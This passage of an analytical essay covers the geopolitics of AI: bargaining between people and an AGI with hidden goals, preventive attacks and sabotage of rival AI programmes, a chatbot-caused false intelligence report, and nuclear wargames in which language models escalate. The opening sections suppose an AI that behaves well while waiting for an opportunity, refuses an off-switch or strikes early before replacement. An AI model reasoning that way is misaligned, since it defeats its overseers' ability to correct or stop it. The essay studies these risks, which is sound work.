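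### When the AI system is the other party

The party whose aims are hidden might be an AI system itself. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model to a conflict between people and AGI. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with human goals, can plan around what others will do, and are roughly as powerful as humans. The AI side could be one system, many copies of one system, or a loose group. It would not need a state of its own, because it could also fight a civil war within an existing country. Goldstein leaves out systems vastly more powerful than people, because they would have little if any need to bargain with us.

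A war between people and AI systems would destroy things that both sides want, so a deal should exist, as it does between states. Goldstein thinks such a deal would be unusually hard to reach. The two sides would have no earlier wars against each other from which to judge their chances. Chemical and biological weapons would do nothing to software, and nobody knows how well the software would do against human armies. The two sides might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Many people doubt that AI systems will ever be more than obedient tools, so they might be too sure of victory and see no reason to offer terms. Bluffing by either side would also be more effective than usual, because outsiders know so little about what AI systems can do.

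A system's goals would be harder to judge than its strength. Developers train modern AI systems on data and rewards rather than writing in their goals directly, and the training may produce goals they did not intend. Brundage notes that it is becoming easier to build systems that know what people want but remains hard to make them care about it. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of good intentions, since a system that wanted to help and one that was waiting for a better opportunity could give the same answers. Small concessions from a rising state are weak evidence for the same reason.

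Goldstein also expects large power shifts. AI systems improve fairly predictably on average as companies add data and computing power, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. Systems that improve themselves could advance even faster. People would know that once they had become the weaker side, any bargain struck today would give them more than their power warranted. Some compromises would themselves shift power. A system that agreed to an off-switch would lose most of its ability to resist later demands, as would people who agreed to let the system improve itself. Fearon described the same problem in disputes over strategic territory, such as the Golan Heights, where whoever gains the high ground can use it in the next war.

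A war would also be hard to limit once it began. Schelling argued that enemies often restrain themselves without any agreement by stopping at an obvious line, such as a coast or the first use of nuclear weapons. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side receives 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or prisoners. Many familiar stopping points would then be missing, and neither side could be confident that the other would recognise the same limits.

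The comparison with a rising state is closest when an AI system has hidden goals, expects to grow stronger and loses little by waiting. It would then have reason to wait, as the rising state did in the timing formula. But a state can usually expect to exist next year with much the same aims, whereas a company may retrain or replace a model within months. A system that expected its developer to replace it soon would be like a rising state that attacks at once because it expects its rival to strike first. It might act early despite poor odds of success, which would be bad for the system but would give people a warning.

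People also have a kind of control over AI systems that no declining state has over its rival. A developer decides how much computing power a system gets, can test copies of it in thousands of staged situations, and can usually switch it off without a war. Sparta had no such control over Athens. The growth of AI is therefore closer to the chosen investments that Debs and Monteiro describe than to the automatic power shifts in Fearon's model, except that the party that fears the shift is also paying for it. Goldstein accordingly suggests that people cap the growth of AI capabilities.

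People's control over AI systems weakens as companies and governments come to depend on them, and as copies spread to computers the developers do not own. Tests may also miss the most important cases, because a system that behaves predictably in a laboratory can behave differently in a new situation. Control is also divided among several parties, so a government deciding whether to switch off a system whose goals it distrusted would have to consider whether its rival would do the same.

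## Whether states would attack a rival's AI programme

A government that distrusts a rival's AI may be able to corrupt the software, cut the power or bomb the data centres. Some writers believe the threat of such a preventive attack already restrains the leading AI powers. Others think a war over AI is unlikely, because leaders would doubt both that the rival's AI was dangerous and that attacking it would help.

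### Four things a government would weigh

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines whether AGI could tempt states to go to war, either to keep its advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival. Burdette and Demelash set aside the technical debate, assume that rapid progress continues and look at the political consequences. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*.

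| Variable | Makes an attack more likely | Makes an attack less likely |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | It will be large, fast and lasting | It will be slow, or the state can catch up |
| How well an attack would work | The rival depends on a few exposed sites | The rival has dispersed, hardened or duplicated its sites |
| What an attack would cost | The fighting would probably stay limited | The attack could start a general war |
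| How inevitable conflict seems | Leaders expect the rival to attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger | Leaders expect tolerable relations with a stronger rival |

The last variable covers coercion as well as war. In Fearon's model, too, fear of later demands is enough by itself.

A low value on one variable can easily offset a high value on another. In the earlier example of a suspected weapons programme, the government considering an attack would lose 10 by attacking and 40 if its rival finished the weapon. With AI, the government has to multiply that 40 by the chance that the rival's project would shift power that far, and again by the chance that an attack would stop it. If each chance is 50 per cent, attacking prevents an average loss of 10, which only just makes up for the loss from the attack itself. If either chance drops to 40 per cent, attacking prevents an average loss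 of only 8 and is not worthwhile.

Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both judgements.

The reason for the second judgement is that a state facing a rival's monopoly, though it has more to fear, would have to act while AGI was still a forecast. Suppose it sees a 20 per cent chance of a decisive shift and a 50 per cent chance that an attack would work. Attacking then saves only 4. A state that has already built AGI knows far more about what a rival's AGI could do, and its own system may have given it better ways to attack. If it puts both chances at 80 per cent, attacking saves about 26.

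The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly in this way before 1949, but it had few bombs and no assurance of victory. A state with a monopoly on AGI might be less constrained. Another RAND paper, whose abstract appears in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, also considers both the moment when a rival seems about to win the race and the moment when the winner faces challengers.

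According to the passages Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. The more they convince leaders that AGI will transform the balance of power, the more they may encourage an attack. But if leaders are kept ignorant, they might discover the problem during a crisis, when they would have only days to think about it.

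### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that preventive attacks on AI projects are so easy to carry out that the threat of them already works as a deterrent. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could still destroy the other after being attacked. Under MAIM, a state that tries to achieve AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished.

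The rivals have two reasons to do so. If the developer keeps control of a vastly superior AI, it could dominate them. If it loses control, the AI could endanger every country, including theirs. A rival does not need to know which of these will happen in order to want the project stopped. No treaty is necessary either, because in Hendrycks and colleagues' account governments only have to recognise the situation they are in. They set out an example of an escalation ladder for such attacks:

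| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and breaking into their devices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing models, quietly spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Openly hacking data centres or power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres at once, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

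Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage of a rival's AI programme to Stuxnet, the malware meant to disrupt Iran's uranium enrichment without being noticed. Sabotage of AI training could be hard to detect because training results are unpredictable even when nothing has gone wrong. Engineers may blame a disappointing model on their own methods and never suspect sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues think that bombing data centres would probably be unnecessary.

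A state could try to protect its project by burying the data centre, since no defence can currently protect one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is impractical. Construction would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data centre and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. The world's largest supercomputer would have to be cooled underground, and it could hardly be enlarged later if the project needed ten times as many chips. Hackers and disloyal employees would still be a danger, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

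Although Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default, they accept that governments would have to maintain it. Each government would need to know what its rivals would do at each level of escalation, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war. Governments would also have to keep large numbers of AI chips away from reckless regimes and extremists, who might not be deterred. Better cyber weapons would reduce the need for missiles, and building data centres far from cities would limit deaths if missiles were used. Inspections could distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections and, to protect a site's secrets, report only whether it complied.

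The most unusual condition is that states agree not to fortify their data centres. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will delay superintelligence and give governments a reason to accept inspection in return for safety from sabotage, but they do not expect it to last for decades.

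### Why sabotage may not deter

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Under nuclear deterrence, an attacker risks a punishment far worse than anything it could gain, whereas under MAIM a state mainly risks the failure of its AI project, and it may accept that risk.

In the earlier example, a weapons programme cost 5 and would bring 50, while an attack stopped the programme and inflicted a loss of 30, so a chance of attack of about 56 per cent was enough to deter the state from building. If sabotage stops the programme but does no other damage, building remains worthwhile until the chance of sabotage reaches 90 per cent. Quiet sabotage is unlikely to start a war, whereas an attack damaging enough to deter at lower odds is more likely to start one.

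A state whose training runs are covertly sabotaged has no reason to give up if it never learns why they failed. Engineers who expect sabotage may also blame a rival for an ordinary fault, and their government may retaliate.

MAIM drew responses within weeks. In March 2025, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr assessed it for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In April, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, proposed changes so that MAIM would meet the conditions for deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued the same month that mutual sabotage of AI probably would not work. The central question in the debate is whether a saboteur could detect a dangerous project in time, recognise it as dangerous, and stop it for long enough without starting a wider war.

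Before attacking, a state would have to find out what its rival's AI programme was doing. Hendrycks and colleagues are confident that it could, because a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or the messaging service Slack would be enough to spy on most companies. That may be true of today's companies, but a government project that expected sabotage would keep its engineers off such tools. Even a spy who stole the engineers' messages would learn only what they believe about their system, and developers are often unsure what a new model can do.

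A saboteur also needs a red line that everyone knows will trigger sabotage if crossed. Because AI improves gradually, that line is harder to draw than it is for nuclear weapons, where a test is unmistakable. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that no single threshold marks the arrival of superintelligence. If Chinese systems always remained nearly as good as American ones, China would probably not lose its power merely because the United States reached some level a week earlier. The threat to a rival depends on the size of the gap, and a developer can widen the gap in steps too small to justify an attack. Schelling called this "salami tactics".

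However, IAPS also considers the possibility that one group automates AI research and turns a slight lead into an enormous one. The last step would then be much larger than all the earlier ones, and rivals would have to act before it, based on steps that each looked harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on inspections to identify the projects that matter. But a developer can use the same chips to answer customers' questions one month and do AI research the next, so inspections would have to be nearly continuous.

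Whether a strike could stop a project depends heavily on how many sites it uses. Suppose an attacker has a 70 per cent chance of destroying each data centre, and so the same chance of stopping a project housed in one. If the developer spreads the project over ten and could carry on with any two, that chance falls to about 15 per cent. Training across distant sites is harder than training in one place, but developers who fear attack have good reason to learn how. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that AI development may become less centralised and suggest that inspections could help if it does. They also point out that a state can threaten targets unrelated to AI, a threat that dispersal does not weaken.

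Dispersal also makes the defender more vulnerable to espionage, because spies have more sites and staff to target. A developer could try to stop leaks by keeping everything in one guarded compound, but its rival would then have only one target to attack.

Even a successful attack may only delay the rival. Stuxnet is thought to have ruined about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. AI developers would also keep what they had learned and any copies of the model stored elsewhere. Suppose again that the attacker would lose 40 if the rival succeeded and 10 by attacking, and that a loss next year counts for 0.9 of the same loss today. Delaying the rival's success by two years is worth 7.6 to the attacker, less than the 10 it loses by attacking. A three-year delay is worth 10.8, slightly more than that loss. Attacking is more worthwhile if the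 attacker can use the time to catch up, and less so if the victim rebuilds in secret and wants revenge.

Hendrycks and colleagues speak of postponing superintelligence, which would not require a single attack to end a project for good but would require rivals to be willing to attack repeatedly. Israel and the United States were at war with Iran again eight months after their first war with it.

Escalation is the most serious worry. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay on RAND's blog about the geopolitics of AGI, calls MAIM compelling but objects that the great powers would be enforcing limits on AI by threatening one another with force. It recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Hendrycks and colleagues address escalation in general with their ladder, on which cyberattacks come well before missiles. But the ladder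 is useful only if both sides interpret it the same way. A cyberattack on a power plant that feeds a data centre may also cut power to a hospital or an air base, and the victim has to decide within hours whether more attacks will follow.

The two sides of this debate give governments opposite advice about protecting data centres. Burdette and Demelash want AI developers to invest in dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that an attack achieves less. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. Under MAIM, the same investments would be alarming because they would look like preparation for an unstoppable bid for dominance. The two sides disagree about what would lead a state to attack. Protecting data centres makes everyone safer if leaders are unlikely to attack unless the target is tempting.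 But if leaders will attack anyone who seems about to win, starting to build these defences gives them a reason to attack before the work is finished.

The claim that MAIM already exists is hard to test. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves wrote that corporations were financing several projects aimed at superintelligence, which suggests that fear of sabotage had not discouraged their owners. A supporter could reply that no project had yet come close enough to provoke a rival. That may be right, but it would mean that the deterrent has not yet been tested on a project that is close enough.

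### The trap in racing to win

Katzke and Futerman (2024) gave a different argument for the danger of attack in *The Manhattan Trap*. They addressed people who want the United States to race China to superintelligence. In 2024 a US congressional commission had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. Katzke and Futerman took the assumptions of those who favour a race and asked what else follows from them, without arguing about whether superintelligence is near.

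The case for racing rests on two assumptions. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. This would require a sudden leap in capability, since others could keep up with gradual progress, and the leap would also have to defeat the other side's nuclear deterrent. The other is that governments care most about survival and understand what superintelligence would mean.

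If both assumptions hold, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories behind it. They would have to attack before the project succeeded, since by assumption nothing could deter the United States afterwards. Katzke and Futerman, like Delaney, call this kind of preventive attack preemptive.

Katzke and Futerman argue that even a government that wants to survive might attack the United States, because it could hope to keep the war limited by using cyber operations, conventional missiles or perhaps a few small nuclear weapons. Suppose China thought an American AI project had a 20 per cent chance of ending China's independence, and that a limited strike would halve that chance but add a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war. Striking would reduce China's total risk of disaster from 20 to about 15 per cent.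 If the strike added a 12 per cent risk of nuclear war, the total would rise to about 21 per cent and China would do better to wait. The availability of non-nuclear weapons might therefore make an attack more likely, because using them seems less likely to bring nuclear retaliation.

Good security does not remove the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the research, the United States gains no lasting lead from its expensive project. If they cannot, China has fewer alternatives to force. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

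- Its rivals do not grasp what superintelligence would mean. But then they are not racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- The United States hides how far it has got. This is unlikely, because rivals can watch its construction sites, electricity use, supply chains and researchers.
- China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning to leave the American project alone. That requires a very close race, in which neither side can spare time or computing power for safety.

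Katzke and Futerman also cite war games of an AI race by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in which states that had fallen behind regularly ended up fighting. Players risk nothing by starting a war, so the games are better evidence that governments will consider war than that they will start one.

The argument is strongest against someone who fully accepts both assumptions. Many people who favour competing hard in AI believe something weaker, for example that a lead would bring wealth and better weapons but leave nuclear deterrence intact. Rivals would have much less reason to attack to prevent a lead of that kind. Katzke and Futerman grant this, and say that a state can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. But a rival cannot easily tell which of the two a state is pursuing. If a government tells its voters it will dominate the world with AI, leaders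 in Beijing may believe it, even if the government said so only to win a budget.

### Three models of the race

Whether governments end up in this position depends partly on how they value the outcomes. In December 2025 RAND described one of its own studies, which treats the race between the United States and China as a possible prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Each country can push for AGI as fast as possible, for fear that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge, or it can decide that the dangers outweigh the benefits of being first and cooperate to manage them. The study found that incentives would keep favouring faster development until governments design ways to coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the global risks. It adds that its model does not capture the full complexity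 of the present race.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) analysed several versions of such a game. The last version adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and AI that does not do what its developers intend. Root found that including these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

A simple game with invented payoffs shows how that can happen. In the first column, racing is the better choice in every case. In the second column, each state that races also creates a danger that lowers both states' payoffs by 3.

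| Outcome for one state | Without shared danger | With shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| It races alone | 12 | 9 |
| Both race | 4 | −2 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | −3 |

Once the danger is included, a state prefers to hold back if it expects its rival to do so, because holding back gives it 10 and racing gives it 9, but it still prefers to race if it expects its rival to race. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to hold back.

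Katzke and Futerman believe that this second kind of game, which they call a trust dilemma, describes superintelligence. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that the other will. They therefore argue that governments do not need perfect ways of checking on each other.

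That threshold is low because, in the example, a state that holds back alone gets 0, only one less than it would get in a race. But those who argue for racing assume that the loser would be at the winner's mercy. If holding back alone were worth −20, the threshold would rise from 11 to 72 per cent, and governments would need much better evidence of each other's restraint. A trust dilemma is easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma, but it may still be hard.

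Besides racing or holding back, a state could attack its rival's programme. Suppose that attacking would be worth −1 to the state in the table. Without the shared danger, a state that expects its rival to race can get 4 by racing too, so it has no reason to attack. With the shared danger, racing brings it only −2, so attacking is its best choice. Knowing that AI is dangerous to everyone therefore helps only governments that trust each other to hold back, and it strengthens the case for an attack among those that do not.

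### Whether leaders would believe the threat

Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would reason in this way, at least for now. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and no concrete evidence that it is possible, so they are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. This lowers the risk of preventive war, although it may also keep them from seeing the danger of losing control of their own systems. It is unclear whether cyberattacks would eliminate a rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China resorting to bombing and going to war with a nuclear power over what Rendall and colleagues call "ostensibly harmless activity".

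The difficulty of justifying an attack is a strong reason to doubt that a state would launch one. In 1962 President Kennedy could show allies and the public photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. A president who bombed a Chinese data centre would have to persuade them that computers which might also serve banks and schools were about to overturn the balance of power. Intelligence agencies would have to stand behind that claim, and since the invasion of Iraq many people would want to see the evidence first.

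The science fiction argument is weaker. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" That falls short of believing that a rival's AI could disarm a nuclear power within months, but leaders who already see AI as a contest with a single winner could quickly come to believe it after one alarming demonstration. Rendall and colleagues accept that the risk of attack would be greatest if the other side's best systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

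Taiwan, which China claims, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues also think an AI race would worsen the existing tension there and make a crisis more likely to become a war. AI would then be one motive among several, as Levy thought preventive motives usually are. A war or blockade could stop the supply of chips, which would let China slow American AI without bombing American soil. China would lose chips too, but it might expect to suffer less because US export controls already limit which ones it can buy.

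### Proposals and attacks in 2026

In 2026 an analyst named Stokes wrote that in some circumstances the United States should consider military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system, including preventive strikes before China had developed AGI. Officials would have to choose the targets and weapons, and consider whether the strikes might start a full-scale war with China. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington non-profit, warned of the dangers of such strikes.

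Stokes's proposal concerns the case that Burdette and Demelash thought less likely, an attack to stop a rival from getting AGI. Their four variables mostly weigh against such an attack. American planners could not be sure that Chinese AGI was near or that it would be decisive. They could probably find the largest data centres, but might miss smaller ones or sites that China rents abroad. China has nuclear weapons. Only the fourth variable clearly favours attack, and only for those in Washington who already think conflict with China is inevitable. Even so, a published discussion of strikes can affect Chinese plans. Officials in Beijing may move computers underground or disperse them as a precaution, and Americans may then wonder what they are hiding.

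In March 2026, during its war with the much stronger United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Amazon, one of the largest sellers of computing power, rents its machines to companies and governments for all kinds of work. The attack showed that a government at war will treat commercial data centres as targets, and that a state can reach them without leading in AI or having nuclear weapons. It also supports the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that large buildings above ground are vulnerable.

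The attack is much weaker evidence about preventive war. Iran was already fighting, so it did not start a war to stop an AI programme. The data centres were outside the United States, in two countries without nuclear weapons, and hitting them was one of several ways to hurt an American company and the Gulf states that host American forces. A Chinese strike on a data centre in Virginia, or an American strike on one in Inner Mongolia, would start a war between nuclear powers. The attack is more comparable to a strike made during a war that had already begun for other reasons, perhaps over Taiwan. Each side could then attack the other's AI programme at little extra risk, and a government that had never meant to fight over AI might use the opportunity to set its rival back.

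## How AI advice and speed affect the pressure to strike in a crisis

A government in a war or crisis will often have AI advice when it decides whether to strike. It reaches its threshold for striking first, and attacks, when it thinks a rival's attack is likely enough. AI can change the government's estimate of that likelihood and how long officials have to check it.

### From sensor to leader

Suppose a satellite detects the flare of a missile launch 20 minutes before the missile would land. Analysts take eight minutes to decide whether the flare is real and where the missile is heading. Commanders take another five to prepare options, which leaves the leader seven minutes to decide. If software cuts the first two steps to five minutes in total, the leader has 15 minutes. But the gain disappears if the rival moves its missiles close enough to arrive in 12 minutes, or if commanders use the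 time they save to fire sooner.

| Step | How AI can save time | Error it can add | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Flags unusual signals at once | Mistakes a research rocket for an attack | One instrument that disagrees with the rest |
| Analyst | Searches thousands of reports | Misreads a document or invents a link | A report that a tired analyst overlooked |
| Commander | Drafts plans and lists targets | Puts a wrong target high on the list | A school or hospital among the targets |
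| Leader | Answers questions quickly | Makes weak evidence sound certain | A peaceful explanation that advisers left out |

Errors involving older computers have come from both the machines and the people using them. In September 1983, Soviet warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warning. In July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them.

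Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a 1983 missile warning to be false, knew the satellite system that produced it and had reasons to distrust it. A leader deciding whether to strike usually sees only a short summary, and may not know that an AI system wrote part of it.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report circulated across the US military that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An armed party was getting ready and military aircraft were already in the air, according to Ynetnews' account of CNN's reporting, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

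Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely and found that an analyst had prepared it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the material on board. The operation did not go ahead. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

The analyst worked at US Special Operations Command and had asked the chatbot about intelligence that the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii had supplied on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference may be small, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing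 lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Military officials are used to trusting reports in the standard format, so a chatbot's guess looked to them like finished intelligence. The mix of sources could also have misled them, because intercepts and public records can seem to confirm each other even when only the chatbot has connected them. Intelligence experts told CNN that the US government has no single set of standards for checking what such tools produce. Meanwhile, under its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon aims to give AI models to about three million military and civilian staff.

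CNN's story relies on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command responded to CNN. Other outlets have repeated the story without confirming it independently. The summary of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) blames the analyst for misidentifying the cargo, whereas CNN's sources blamed the chatbot. If the analyst passed on the chatbot's answer without checking it, both made a mistake.

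One of the sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". That is one person's judgement, though some commentators have treated it as established fact. Biddle (2026) wrote in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction.

An earlier case suggests that war was far from certain. In 1993 American officials said that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, and an inspection in a Saudi port found no such chemicals. American intelligence made that mistake without using a chatbot. China protested angrily, but no fighting followed. The 2026 operation was more dangerous because armed Americans would have boarded the ship during a regional war, and any shooting could have killed Chinese sailors.

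Officials caught the error because they had time to ask where the report came from. They usually have hours to ask such questions about a ship at sea, but they would have only minutes if a missile were in flight.

### Three chatbots in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how AI models behave when they make the decisions themselves. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

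In every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it would do and chose what it would actually do, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and were based on Kahn's escalation ladder. The models saw descriptions of the options without numbers.

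Deadlines had the clearest effect on GPT-5.2. In games without one, it was usually restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight, and the highest level of escalation it typically reached rose from moving battlefield nuclear weapons forward to threatening the enemy's cities. In one game, a contest over minerals, whoever held more territory after turn 15 would take everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and ordered a limited nuclear strike, reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and it won the game. Claude did worse with deadlines, winning only two of six games with one and all six without.

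A deadline puts the losing side in a position much like that of a declining state in the last year before its power drops. It gains nothing more by waiting, so even a very risky attack can look better than accepting the loss. GPT-5.2's opponents did not predict its escalation under a deadline. On the turn when GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign, Gemini predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. An adviser that has been cautious for weeks could therefore give very different advice on the last day of an ultimatum. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 reluctant, but not unwilling, to escalate, though he could not confirm this from outside the company.

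Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. In one scenario, he told each side that its opponent might launch a nuclear attack within hours, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that hesitation meant annihilation. Two models given this same reason for preemption could reach opposite decisions. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn of one game. In another game of the same scenario, Claude noted that its intelligence had significant gaps, opened by returning its forces to their starting positions, and went on to win.

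Other scenarios pitted a rising power against a declining one. In all of these games, Payne found models arguing for action before the balance of power shifted, which he counts as support for power transition theory. But the declining side's instructions included a warning that looking weak would speed its decline, so the models may simply have been responding to that warning.

The scoring also rewarded escalation. A player that chose a more violent option than its opponent gained territory, and the size of the gain depended on the gap between the two choices. A player could also win with a nuclear knockout. These rules make it less surprising that no model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only about a quarter of the time.

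Payne also included accidents. Each nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more violent than the player intended, and only that player knew it was an accident. If the chance is 10 per cent per move, a player that makes ten such moves has a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated lesser choices by GPT-5.2.

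### What the 95 per cent figure counts

Press reports gave the 95 per cent figure different meanings because Payne uses it for two counts. In 20 of the 21 games, both sides signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. At least one side crossed the threshold for battlefield nuclear use, also in 20 games. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), mentions signalling in its headline but quotes Payne on battlefield use. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported that a weapon exploded in 20 games.

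The number of games with a nuclear explosion may be lower, because Payne's category for battlefield use covers every option from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two that are only threats to destroy cities. A game could count because a player made such a threat, even if nobody used a nuclear weapon. The only game outside the category was GPT-5.2's match against itself, which lasted 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling.

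### What the games show about people

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that wargames between models provide data about models, not human leaders. Researchers run wargames to see how people reason under pressure, including what they fear and which reports they distrust. A language model has learned from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve far more than accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private. A model that learned from the public record would probably be more aggressive than the officials who wrote it.

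Payne accepts that researchers would have to compare the models with people before using them to study human crises. His results matter more directly where people take advice from the models. He told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but that chatbots already advise human strategists (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth, the Stanford political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to teams of national security experts and to language models. The two groups broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and were strongly affected by changes in the scenario. The study is better evidence about AI advice than Payne's games because it compares people and models facing the same crisis.

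An earlier set of wargames, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) by Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, tested the fear of being disarmed. The games put 580 players in a crisis where some teams had a cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command and some learned that their own command was vulnerable. Vulnerable teams did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, although Schelling's reciprocal fear might suggest that they would. Overconfidence was the greater danger, because teams that trusted their cyber weapon attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. If real leaders behave this way, an AI adviser that overstates a strike's chance of success could do more harm than one that reports its uncertainty.

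In *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* (2020), the psychologist Paul Slovic and the cyber policy scholar Herbert Lin argued that people are poorly equipped to make decisions about nuclear war. People's feelings about deaths do not grow in proportion to the number killed, so a million deaths can seem little worse than a thousand. When people weigh several goals, they also tend to favour the one that is easiest to justify, and leaders can usually justify protecting national security more easily than sparing foreign civilians.

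In surveys reported in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that a clear majority of Americans would approve of a nuclear attack that killed two million Iranian civilians if they believed it would save 20,000 American soldiers. Payne was struck by how little horror about nuclear weapons there was in his models' responses, but people answering hypothetical questions can show just as little. No leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, perhaps partly out of fear of real consequences, which neither a survey nor a simulation can reproduce.

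### Automated nuclear threats

Some teams in Schneider's games responded to a vulnerable command system by automating their nuclear forces or letting junior commanders fire. Governments usually take such steps to guarantee retaliation, as the Soviet Union did with Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that a government could also use automation to support an aggressive threat.

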